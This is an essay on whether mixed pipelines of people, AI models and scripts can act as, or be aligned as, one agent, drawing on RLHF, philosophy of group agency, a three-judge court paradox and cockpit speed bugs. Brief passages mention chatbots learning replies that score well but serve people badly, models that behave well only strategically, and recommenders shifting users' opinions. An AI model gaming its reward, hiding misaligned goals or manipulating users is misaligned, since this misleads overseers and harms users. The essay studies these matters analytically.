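# Whether a mixed pipeline of humans, models and scripts can be aligned as one agent

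## What a mixed pipeline is, and what would make it one agent

A mixed pipeline is a chain of people, AI models and scripts (fixed programs) that together produce something none of them produces alone. Such pipelines produce commercial chatbots, some welfare debts, and the speeds that an airliner's crew and instruments determine before a landing. Each person, model or script that does part of the work is a member of the pipeline. Only the people, and perhaps some of the models, can intend anything by what they do.

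The first question about these chains is whether a whole chain can be a single agent with its own goal. The second is whether anyone can align it, that is, get it to act reliably as the people it should serve intend.

### One answer, from rater to release

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares two chatbot replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply tells the user to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm reply calls panic a normal reaction and suggests one quick practice run, then rest. People have come to expect warm replies from chatbots, and Lambert credits this largely to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model towards outputs that people, or a model that predicts their choices, rate highly.

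*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes what became the standard method. OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The researchers started from GPT-3, a model that had learned to predict the next word of web text, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. A rater then ranked between four and nine replies to one prompt, which yielded a lot of data because a ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs. In the example, a rater who has never met the panicking user ranks the warm reply above the blunt one.

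No company can keep a rater on hand for every reply a chatbot produces in training. The researchers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to supply a score in the rater's place. It takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, r. Training adjusts these numbers until the gap between two replies matches, as nearly as possible, the odds that a rater would choose one over the other:

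P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the warm reply scores one point more than the blunt one, the predicted chance that a rater chooses it is about 73 per cent. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50 per cent. The raters at OpenAI agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons. The reward models did about as well, predicting the choices of raters whose data they were trained on 72.4 per cent of the time and those of other raters 69.6 per cent of the time. How one score should represent people who disagree is a separate problem.

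The next step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. A score used this way is called a reward signal. The researchers also subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot's wording moves away from that of the version trained on the contractors' answers. Without a constraint like this, the chatbot can learn to write replies that score well but serve people badly, because, as Lambert notes, the reward signal is at best a proxy for what people want.

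Filters, which are rules or classifiers that remove data or block outputs, work at several points in the pipeline. At OpenAI, one filter removed personal details from the training prompts, and a cap limited each user to 200 prompts. The other safety methods that Ouyang and colleagues survey include a script that blocks certain words while the model is writing. The reply about the presentation contains nothing to block, so it passes.

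Last, people decide whether to release the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how staff made this decision for ChatGPT at the time. They weighed the results of automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat, hands-on use by experienced staff, safety evaluations, and a trial with a small number of users. The post also describes training on several reward signals at once, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

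It is hard to say who wrote the reply that the user reads. The raters ranked other replies to other prompts. The reward model only scores text. The staff approved the chatbot before this reply existed. The chatbot produced the words, but after its first training alone, it would have continued the user's sentence with whatever tends to follow such sentences on the web.

The chain also runs more than once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes production RLHF as an ongoing process in which developers keep revising the preference data, safety policies and reward models. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. RLHF is now only one of several stages, so the chain has gained members. Lambert places RLHF between training on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check.

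### Alignment and agency come apart

Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that acts in accordance with its users' intentions, which in practice they took to mean helpful, honest and harmless. They acknowledged that several groups shaped those intentions. The raters were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and settled doubtful cases. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and a customer may want people to spend as long as possible on its platform when those people may not want to. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that nobody can train a system that matches everyone's preferences at once. Calling a pipeline aligned is therefore not very informative without specifying whom it is aligned with.

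Misalignment can also build up slowly through drift, a growing gap between what the whole pipeline does and what its members intend. Lambert mentions that RLHF is known to favor longer replies. A pipeline is drifting if its chatbot's replies grow a little longer with every round of training, though no rater, engineer or manager wants long replies.

None of this requires the pipeline to be an agent, meaning something that represents the world, has goals, and acts on the world to pursue them. An alarm clock that rings at the set time does what its owner intends, and we don't need to attribute goals to it. A firm may be a very capable agent and still act against the interests of nearly everyone it deals with. Whether the pipeline is an agent matters for repairs. If it is only an assembly of parts, fixing the faulty part fixes the problem, but if the whole adapts in pursuit of something, the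 other members may adjust to the repair and produce the old result by a different route.

### Three tests of agency

The most permissive test comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which counts any system as a genuine believer if treating it as a rational agent yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its position in the world, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants in light of those beliefs. Dennett also describes two other strategies, predicting a system from its physical make-up, as a cook predicts what happens to a pot left on the burner, and predicting it from its design, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring when set, whatever its parts.

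This does not let in everything, because the stance has to predict something that would otherwise be hard to predict. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but Dennett replies that this prediction is worthless, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put. People are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it then works is an objective matter. Dennett imagines Martians who can calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would still miss something real if they failed to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

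An RLHF pipeline has some of this robustness. Raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at about the same rate as those who had. We can therefore predict the pipeline's behaviour better by assuming that it produces what people like these raters approve of than by listing who ranked what. The pipeline passes Dennett's test only narrowly, because an engineer could make the same prediction from the design, knowing that the training algorithm is meant to raise the score.

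The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, requires more. An agent must have states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. A person believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. List treats success with the intentional stance as good evidence that something meets these conditions, whereas for Dennett such success is all it takes to meet them. Pedestrians who happen to share a street do not form an agent. Neither do workers on strike, even though they act together, because the individuals still do all the acting. A firm or a court can be a group agent, meaning an organised collective that is an agent over and above its members, though philosophers dispute how literally to take this.

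List also argues that agency can have different physical bases, which are biological in animals, electronic in robots and social in organisations. The boundaries between the three may blur as organisations adopt technology, and in a mixed pipeline they already have. The RLHF case has something to match each of List's conditions for agency. The reward model represents what raters like, the reward signal supplies a direction, and the chatbot acts. But these are different members of the pipeline, so their presence does not establish that they work together as the single entity List's conditions require, one whose actions flow from its own representations and goals.

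*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that does bear on how the ingredients work together. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will set a different price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not behave any differently if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

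Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can choose left or right, but there is ice on the floor. With probability p = 0.75 the mouse moves the way it chose, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese lies on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese in two ways: it moves as chosen and the cheese is there, or it slips left and the cheese happens to be on the left. Hence:

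P(cheese | choose right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Choosing left gives 0.30. If we move the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. Left is also better if the cheese stays where it was but the ice is more slippery, with p at 0.25, because the mouse will probably slip to the right. If both change at once, right is again the better choice. A clockwork mouse that always rolls right would do as well as the real one in the original set-up, but it would keep rolling right after any of these changes. We can therefore distinguish the two mice by changing the consequences of their choices, but not by watching them in the original set-up.

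The condition that the mouse knows is essential, because a real mouse that didn't know would also keep going right. Kenton and colleagues therefore imagine the mouse learning from many repeated trials.

The same method can show what an agent wants. Suppose the experimenter changes the setup so that where the mouse ends up no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that cared about being in the right-hand square for its own sake would still respond to changes in the ice, but one that wanted to be there only to get the cheese would stop responding.

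### Where the agent sits in an RLHF pipeline

A thermostat alone fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, because it would go on switching its heater as before if the heater were rewired to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it passes, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, a point that matters a good deal for chatbots. Once training ends, the learned policy (the rule that maps situations to actions) is frozen, and in general it will not change if its actions begin to have different effects. Retraining in the altered environment would produce a different policy, so on this account the agent is the training process.

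The words "in general" matter more now than in 2022. A chatbot's weights stay fixed after release, but it keeps reading new text. If someone tells a capable model that a command which used to save a file now deletes it, the model can use another command. So within a conversation, a frozen model may pass the test for consequences that someone describes to it. It has no comparable way to detect that warm replies have stopped helping people with their presentations, unless someone mentions that in the conversation too.

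Moving the cheese has several counterparts in the pipeline, with different results. If engineers alter the reward model so that blunt replies score higher and then run the training again, the chatbot becomes blunt. If the raters' own taste changes, the chatbot follows only after someone collects new comparisons. If warm replies begin to leave users worse prepared while raters still like them, no step in the training responds to the change, though staff might notice it if they look at the right evidence before the next release. So the training by itself behaves like something that pursues a score, and with regular new ratings it behaves like something that pursues raters' approval. Whether the pipeline as a whole pursues the good of users depends on what a few people look at and whether they act on it.

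A chatbot trained against a reward model, which is a copy of the raters' judgement, can still adapt to its own influence on the raters. Kenton and colleagues describe how this happens in recommendation systems. Everitt and colleagues had proposed in 2021 that a recommender should aim at the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks, and argued that it would then have no incentive to shift users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the user model comes from. If developers fit it to past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations changes the model, which changes what the system recommends. The system is then adapting to its own influence on people. Reward models are also fitted to people's past choices, so with each new round of comparisons, a chatbot's influence on raters can change the reward model and, through it, the chatbot.

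### The boundary objection

In these examples, the answer depended on whether one drew the line around the chatbot, the training process, or the raters and staff as well. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this dependence is general. They take a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each of the four depends on a prior choice by the observer. An observer may or may not count a stick as part of the person using it. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees" perfectly, so the observer needs a further criterion for which goals count as meaningful. Whether a system adapts depends on which differences in behaviour the observer counts as changes. The argument is philosophical, and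 they leave a formal proof to later work. On the source of action, though, they cite Kenton and colleagues, who concede that what their method identifies as an agent depends on which variables the modeller includes.

The concession has practical consequences, as *Discovering Agents* shows with one of its cases. Some learning systems combine an actor, which chooses actions by following a critic's advice, with a critic, which only tries to advise accurately on how much reward each action will bring. An analyst who models the critic as the sole agent will wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence the reward, when the actor and critic together steer towards it. Modelling the two as a single agent reveals this incentive. The method can also err in the other direction by merging a human and a robot who share one goal into a single agent, a result that Kenton and colleagues themselves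 count as a mistake.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. In their example, a mouse in a maze may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour may fit all three. When they add a second mouse and each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions and becomes intractable. A pipeline with forty raters, several models and a release committee is much harder to model because it has many more interacting decision-makers.

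The objection is valid, but weaker than the titles suggest. Dennett's reply to the charge of subjectivity applies here too. An observer may choose the boundary freely, but once it is fixed, whether the thing inside it adapts to a given change is a matter of fact, and people can be wrong about it. Some boundaries also allow better predictions than others. Anyone who draws the boundary around the released chatbot alone will be surprised when the next version behaves differently, and Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible basis for choosing a frame. The objection does rule out saying that a pipeline "is an agent" without specifying the boundary and a change to which it adapts. The difficulty about computation is harder to overcome. It means that applying the adaptation test to real pipelines will require informed judgement and won't produce a number.

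### Four questions for any pipeline

Given a boundary, four questions apply to any mixed pipeline, and to a court or a cockpit as readily as to a chatbot:

1. Does the whole adapt when the consequences of its actions change?
2. What goal does its behaviour fit?
3. Did any member intend the result?
4. Did the correction act on a part or on the whole?

Nobody can change the conditions of a past event and run it again, so an answer to the first question has to rest on what people and machines did when circumstances changed. The second question asks how well a goal fits the behaviour, because behaviour is usually consistent with more than one goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that the more capable a system is, the less its good behaviour reveals about its alignment, since a system with the wrong objective may behave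 well because doing so is useful to it. It also describes the evidence for deliberate scheming by AI systems as limited and often anecdotal.

Intention is a separate question because a pipeline's behaviour can fit a goal that nobody in it holds. The rater means to pick the better reply, the engineer to raise a score, and the manager to ship a good product, yet the replies get longer. Retraining the chatbot on shorter examples is a correction to one member, while changing which evidence can stop a release is a correction to how the members work together. If the long replies come back after retraining, the cause probably lies outside the chatbot.

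## A three-judge court whose majority views contradict one another

A court with three judges has no models or scripts in it, so it shows in a simple form how a group's output can differ from its members' views. Suppose the judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour was of a kind that would breach it. The philosophers List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take this example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. The judges' views are as follows:

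| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's views are consistent. Judge 1 thinks there was a contract and the defendant kept to it. Judge 2 thinks there was no contract, but that the defendant did something that would have broken such a contract. Judge 3 thinks there was a contract and the defendant broke it. But the majority views in the bottom row contradict one another, because each condition for liability has majority support while a majority rejects liability. This happens because a different pair of judges accepts each condition, and only Judge 3 accepts both.

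Legal scholars use the term doctrinal paradox for this situation, in which the court reaches opposite verdicts depending on whether it counts votes on the conditions or on liability. List and Pettit describe a broader problem, the discursive dilemma, in which a group that settles linked questions by majority vote may end up with a set of views that no rational person would hold. To rule this out, the group must be ready to overrule a majority of its members on some question. Mongin (2012) reviews the theory that grew out of these two problems and insists on distinguishing them.

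The dilemma can arise even when the questions come up at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere, and the earlier votes bear on the answer. The dilemma depends on the questions being linked. Combining people's rankings of separate options is a different task, which the Borda count does by giving points for each place in a ranking.

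### Why a better voting rule does not help

The obvious response is to replace majority voting with something better. List and Pettit proved that this cannot work if the replacement has to meet a few modest-sounding conditions. An aggregation rule is any procedure, stated or implicit, that turns many judgements into one. They ask three things of it:

- **Universal domain.** The rule must work for every possible combination of members' views, as long as each member's own views are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.
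- **Anonymity.** It must not matter who holds which view. If two judges swapped all their opinions, the court's position would stay the same.
- **Systematicity.** The rule must treat all questions alike. The group's answer to a question may depend only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

The group's views must also meet the standards that its members' views meet. They must be complete, meaning that the group accepts either each proposition on the agenda or its negation; consistent, meaning that it never accepts both; and deductively closed, meaning that it accepts every proposition on the agenda that follows from those it has accepted. The theorem states that no aggregation rule satisfies all these requirements for a group of two or more whose agenda contains two independent propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim.

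The table contains most of the proof. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that the court's answer on a proposition can depend only on how many judges support it, so the court must treat propositions with equal support alike. Three propositions have exactly two supporters each: there was a contract (Judges 1 and 3), there was a breach (Judges 2 and 3), and the defendant is not liable (Judges 1 and 2). The court must therefore accept all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because contract and breach together imply liability. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that the defendant is liable, since it has not accepted the opposite. But liability implies a contract, which the court has not accepted.

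The argument extends to larger courts. If we add one judge who says yes to everything and another who says no to everything, each of the three propositions gains one supporter, so all three still have equal support. For an even number of judges, List and Pettit use a case in which half the judges accept liability and half reject it, so the court must accept both answers or neither.

The proof doesn't depend on majority voting, so it applies equally to a two-thirds rule, a unanimity rule, and a rule under which the minority wins. Systematicity is the condition most open to challenge, and List and Pettit themselves call it demanding. A court has a reason to treat liability differently from the other two questions, because the law defines liability in terms of those two.

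### What a group can give up

No rule satisfies every condition, so a group has to relax at least one. List and Pettit think relaxing consistency or deductive closure would leave a group with views too irrational to act on. Relaxing one of the other conditions is more promising.

One option is to narrow the range of disagreement, perhaps through discussion. Members do not have to agree, as long as they can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group's views match that person's and are consistent. Our three judges cannot line up like this. Judge 2 is alone on the contract question and must stand at one end, and Judge 1 is alone on the breach question and must stand at the other. That leaves Judge 3 in the middle, but Judge 3 is alone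 in thinking the defendant liable and would also need to be at an end.

Another option is to give one person the authority to settle matters, or at least contradictions, as a company's directors do. A group can also decline to take a position when support is weak. If it votes on k questions and accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members support, it will never contradict itself. With three questions the threshold is more than two-thirds, which in a court of three means unanimity. The judges in the table are not unanimous on any question, so this court would reach no verdict.

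Courts have to reach verdicts, so in practice they choose which votes to count. Under the premise-based procedure, the judges vote on contract and breach, and the court infers liability from those votes. It then finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. The procedure can even produce a result that every member rejects. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should give it up if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects one of these conditions, a different one in each case, and accepts the other two. Every condition therefore passes by two votes to one, and the group gives up the pay rise, although all three members would have voted to keep it.

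Under the conclusion-based procedure, the judges vote only on liability. Most of them find the defendant not liable, but the court cannot give a reason for the verdict. It cannot say that there was no contract or no breach, because most of the judges think there was a contract and most think there was a breach. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen counts this against the procedure as a basis for group agency, because an agent should be able to give reasons for its decisions.

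The premise-based procedure, however, can reward misreporting. Judge 1 thinks there was a contract but wants the defendant found not liable. If Judge 1 votes honestly, the court finds the defendant liable. If Judge 1 votes that there was no contract, only Judge 3 still votes that there was one, and the defendant is found not liable. The court then records that there was no contract, although two of its three judges believe there was. When judges vote directly on liability, Judge 1 has no reason to misreport.

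People may also disagree about which questions are the premises. An employee who is certain that the pay cut is wrong may start from that and infer that one of the three conditions must be false. List and Pettit see no independent way to tell which questions are the premises, so whoever chooses them may also be choosing the verdict.

### A rater, a reward model and a filter as the voters

The same table can describe a mixed pipeline, as in this invented example. A company wants to keep a chatbot reply as a training example if and only if it is helpful and safe. The reply tells a user panicking about a presentation to take a friend's sedative and get some sleep. A human rater finds the reply to the point but dangerous. A reward model scores it low for helpfulness because it is curt, and high for safety because its wording resembles replies that earlier raters passed. A filter checks the reply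 only for length and banned words, and it passes both checks.

| | Helpful? | Safe? | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | yes | no | no |
| Reward model | no | yes | no |
| Rule-based filter | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the pipeline takes a majority vote on each condition and infers the verdict from the results, it keeps the reply, even though the rater and the reward model would both reject it. The filter, which has the crudest evidence of the three, is in the majority on both conditions.

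The theorem also applies to mixed pipelines, because its proof depends only on the pattern of yes and no answers, whether they come from a person, a model or a coin. Anyone who combines such answers one question at a time, with equal weights and the same rule for every question, will sometimes get a contradiction.

The reasons for wanting these conditions in a court apply less well to a pipeline. A filter makes no judgements, and its "yes" under "safe" means only that no banned word occurred, which some engineer decided to treat as a sign of safety. Anonymity is attractive in a court because each judge is entitled to an equal say. A filter has no such entitlement, so the designers can let the rater overrule it without being unfair to anyone.

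The reward model also fits the table awkwardly, because it returns a number and someone has to choose the score above which that number counts as a yes. If the company uses separate scores and cut-offs for "helpful", "safe" and "keep", the model's answers may contradict one another before any vote takes place. List and Pettit assume that each member's judgments are consistent, but they point out that the theorem still holds if inconsistent members are admitted. But raters in RLHF mostly rank replies, and a ranking alone does not raise this problem. It arises where a pipeline combines yes-or-no answers to linked questions, as it may when developers select training data or decide whether to release a model.

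Many pipelines divide the questions among their members, so that raters might judge quality while a filter handles safety. Moen describes a committee version of this, taken from Franz Dietrich and List. Subgroup A has the expertise to decide whether p is true, and subgroup B has the expertise to decide whether p would imply q. A accepts p but denies that it implies q, while B denies p but accepts that it would imply q. The group adopts A's answer about p and B's answer about the implication, and so infers q, which every member of both subgroups rejects.

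Moen calls this a very special case, which is probably right for committees. It looks less special in a pipeline that asks each member only one question. If the company consults the rater only about helpfulness and uses the filter only for safety, it keeps the sedative reply, even though both members did what the company assigned them. No contradiction appears in the records to alert anyone, because nobody recorded what the rater thought about safety.

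This gives some reason to doubt the composition of alignment, the claim that a system built from aligned parts is itself aligned. Consistency is a simpler property than alignment, and a group can lack it even when every member has it. That does not prove the same about alignment, but anyone who relies on the claim has to argue for it, and the argument has to cover the aggregation rule as well as the members.

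### Whether the court is an agent in its own right

A court that holds a defendant liable against the opinion of most of its judges may seem to have an opinion of its own. Realists about group agents think that some organised groups literally do. List argues for realism from explanatory indispensability, because he thinks social scientists cannot explain what certain organised collectives do without treating them as agents. Economists, for instance, model a firm as a rational maximiser of profit, and scholars of international relations often model the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War as rational players in a game. If we can explain a thing's behaviour only by ascribing some property to it, we have grounds for believing that it has the property, though they are provisional because our best theories may turn out to be wrong. We believe in electromagnetic fields on such grounds,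 and List's argument is that we have the same kind of grounds for believing that these collectives are agents.

The court in the table is a weak example for this argument. The votes and the rule fully explain its verdict, so saying that the court believed the defendant liable adds nothing. The argument is more persuasive for a firm that keeps pursuing profit while its staff and methods change.

In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) puts more weight on how a group deals with its contradictions. Majority voting can leave a group with attitudes that could not guide any agent, so a group agent has to keep its own attitudes consistent. In Pettit's simplest procedure, the members vote on each question as it comes up, check the result against their earlier votes, and discuss which vote to give up if they clash. Our court would vote that there was a contract and that it was breached,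 then find that its vote against liability contradicts those two. Whichever vote the judges drop, the court's final position will include something that a majority of them rejects, and the votes alone do not determine which one to drop. For Pettit, this is the sense in which a group must make up a mind of its own. If nobody is willing to give way, the group fails as an agent and may have to dissolve.

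Pettit thinks agency requires more than consistency. A group must also be organised in a way that settles what it would do in new situations. Strangers who form a human chain to save a drowning child act together, but their organisation doesn't settle what they would do for a child on a crumbling cliff. A corporation or a church has procedures for deciding such things. This requirement is close to the adaptation test. A court that only counts votes fails that test, because it would keep counting them the same way if its verdicts started to ruin innocent people. If the judges also meet to review their procedure in light of its results, the court may pass, provided we count those meetings as part of the court.

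In *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form*, Ludwig (2017) denies that the discursive dilemma reveals any agent besides the judges. "We lifted the piano" can be true even if none of us lifted it alone. On Ludwig's analysis, it means that each of us, and nobody else, did something that directly helped to raise the piano. In the same way, three judges can convict a defendant together although none of them convicts anyone alone.

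Ludwig is answering Johannes Himmelreich, who adds due process as a third condition, so that the court convicts even though every judge would acquit. Himmelreich argues that the court convicts intentionally, that no judge intends the conviction, and that the intention must therefore belong to something other than the judges. Ludwig replies that "finding someone guilty" can mean either forming an opinion from the evidence, which each judge does alone, or delivering an official verdict, which only the panel can do. Before the vote, each judge intends that the three of them will convict if each condition gets a majority. Once that has happened, each intends that they convict, while still privately thinking the defendant innocent. This is not irrational, just as it is not irrational for an election official to declare the victory of a candidate they voted against. On Ludwig's account, then, every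 judge intended the conviction, though none agreed with it.

This answer is convincing for courts, where the judges know the procedure and have agreed to it. Ludwig extends the approach to companies in *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), which explains talk of corporate agency through roles that people fill by acting in them intentionally. In a review of Ludwig's book *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, Bratman describes the larger aim as showing the continuity between two people painting a house and the actions of a corporation or a state.

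Mixed pipelines are harder for Ludwig to explain. A filter cannot intend that "we" keep a reply, and a rater who has never heard of the aggregation rule cannot intend to carry it out. Ludwig could say that the engineers who chose the rule are acting and the filter is their tool. But if the rule arose because two teams each added a check without consulting the other, nobody had the kind of intention that the judges have. Pettit faces a similar difficulty, because on Pettit's account human group agents exist only where members knowingly go along with their parts, even if unwillingly. Pettit contrasts them with ant colonies, whose members behave more or less mechanically, but a mixed pipeline has members of both kinds.

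Ludwig also allows for agents that the slogan "only individuals act" seems to rule out. In Ned Block's thought experiment, the citizens of China together carry out the program of a human mind and control a body. Ludwig grants, for the sake of argument, that the right functional organisation is enough for agency. The whole system would then be an individual agent, and its actions would not be the citizens' actions.

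Moen argues, against the realists, that treating a group as an agent sometimes works but predicts behavior less reliably than treating a person as one. In Moen's example, every member of a political party believes that greenhouse gases cause global warming, but two-thirds of them oppose a policy to cut emissions. To make sure that the party rejects the policy, they also vote that the gases do not cause warming. An observer who treated the party as a rational agent would wrongly expect it to accept what the evidence and all its members support. Honest votes would have blocked the policy too, so the false votes were only a precaution, but the example of Judge 1 shows that a false vote can change a verdict. Filters have no preferences about verdicts, so this objection weakens as scripts replace people.

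### Whether the dispute changes the repair

Realists and Ludwig would both begin with the same repair, a new aggregation rule for the court. The correction has to be made to the court as a whole because no judge in the table is at fault, and replacing one with another equally careful judge would not prevent the next contradiction. A realist would call the new rule a change in how the court makes up its mind, while Ludwig would call it a change in what the judges jointly intend to do.

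Neither theory determines which rule the court should adopt. A consistent court can still convict innocent people, and the pipeline that kept the sedative reply was consistent once it inferred its verdict from the two conditions. The choice depends on which mistakes are worse. If keeping a dangerous reply is worse than losing a good one, the company could require every member to pass a reply as safe, and the rater's objection would then be enough to exclude the sedative reply. A script can do part of Pettit's check by flagging cases where the votes on the conditions conflict with the votes on the conclusion, but it can resolve them only if someone has already decided which votes take priority.

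The theories do suggest watching different things after the repair. Someone persuaded by Moen would look at the members' incentives and check whether judges begin to deny that there was a contract once the court starts voting on premises. A realist would also check the group's record to see whether the old pattern of verdicts returns under the new rule. Both checks are worth doing, since neither depends on settling the philosophical question.

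Realism also suggests a way to influence a group from outside. Pettit argues that a group with an authorised voice can make commitments, and that others can hold it to them, in court if necessary. Outsiders can then demand a result and let the group work out how to achieve it. A critic would expect such a promise to last only as long as particular people have reason to keep it. If a pipeline's members belong to several companies, there may be nobody who can make promises for the whole, and outsiders would have to deal with each company separately.

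## An airliner cockpit where crew and instruments keep track of speed together

The three judges were careful, but their combined votes were contradictory. Other mixed systems are more dependable than the people in them. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) describes one, made up of the two pilots, the instruments and the printed cards that keep an airliner at a safe speed as it comes in to land. Hutchins, a cognitive scientist with a pilot's licence, had observed crews on more than 100 airline flights. The procedures come from an airline's manual for the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet. Its cockpit has no AI model, but it does have an autothrottle, a fixed program that can hold a speed the crew select.

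### From cruise to landing

Designers shape an airliner's wings for fast flight. At low speed the wings can stall, meaning they stop producing enough lift, and this is very dangerous near the ground. The crew therefore enlarge the wings as they slow down, by extending slats at the front edge and flaps at the back. Each setting has a minimum speed that leaves a safe margin above the stall, and these speeds are higher for a heavier aircraft. The crew cannot extend everything early, because fast air puts heavy loads on the slats and flaps. They have to make each change near the right speed, so they need a set of speeds for the aircraft's weight that day.

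One pilot flies the aircraft while the other, here called the monitoring pilot, talks to air traffic control, works through the checklists and operates the aircraft's systems. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when the crew have little else to do, the monitoring pilot reads the aircraft's weight from a display and finds the matching card in a booklet of speed cards. There is usually one card for every 2,000 pounds. In Hutchins's illustrations, the display shows 121,600 pounds and the card is the one for 122,000. Each card lists the speeds for its weight, so nobody has to calculate them.

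The monitoring pilot puts the card where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud, and the flying pilot repeats them. Each pilot has an airspeed dial with four black markers on its rim, called speed bugs, and slides them by hand to these positions:

| Speed bug | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 227 knots | Minimum speed with slats and flaps in |
| 177 knots | Minimum speed with slats out and flaps in |
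| 152 knots | Minimum speed with slats out and flaps at 15 degrees |
| 128 knots | Landing speed, with slats out and flaps at 40 degrees |

The aircraft has to slow to 250 knots before it descends through 10,000 feet. From about 7,000 feet above the airfield it slows further, and the needle on each dial moves anticlockwise towards the bug at 227. As the needle gets close, the flying pilot calls out the next setting. The monitoring pilot checks that the speed suits that setting and moves a handle to the matching label. Some airlines require both pilots to confirm that the slats have come out before the speed drops below 227 knots. The crew then repeat these steps for the other settings.

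On the final approach, the monitoring pilot reads "Flight instruments and bugs" from a checklist. Each pilot compares the bugs on one dial with those on the other and with the card, then confirms aloud that they are set and cross-checked. At 500 feet the monitoring pilot calls out, for example, "Five hundred feet, plus four, seven down", meaning the aircraft is 4 knots faster than intended and descending at 700 feet a minute. From the last flap setting on, the monitoring pilot also speaks up whenever the speed is more than 5 knots off.

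The fifth bug is orange and marks the target speed, and its base happens to be about ten knots wide. If the needle points at any part of the base, the speed is within five knots of the target, so a pilot can judge this at a glance without subtracting. An engineer who wrote the specification for the dial in the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that the specification does not set the width of the base. The people who drew the bug only wanted it to be easy to find and never to hide more than one large tick on the scale.

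### Where the memory is

Hutchins thinks the common description of speed bugs as memory aids is inaccurate. A bug lets a pilot simply see whether the needle is close to a marker, instead of remembering the number 128, reading the needle's position on the scale and comparing the two. The pilot's own memory is no better, and may not be involved in recalling the number at all. Yet the right speeds are available ten or fifteen minutes after the crew set the bugs, so Hutchins attributes the memory to the cockpit as a whole.

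This approach is called distributed cognition. It applies the usual questions of cognitive science, about how a system represents and transforms information, to people and their tools together. One practical advantage is that an observer can see a card and hear a call-out but has to infer what is in someone's head. Distributed cognition also makes it easy to see how kinds of storage differ. The booklet serves for the life of the aircraft, and the crew don't alter it in flight. The bugs hold the speeds for one approach, even if something interrupts the pilots. A spoken number is gone in a second, but a pilot can take it in while looking at something else.

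A complete theory of pilots' memories would leave out much of what makes the approach safe. If a relief pilot took over after the crew had set the speed bugs, the approach could continue without anyone telling the new pilot the speeds, as long as that pilot knew what each bug meant. One could accept all this and still say that two pilots remember the speeds with the help of good tools, so the disagreement is partly about words.

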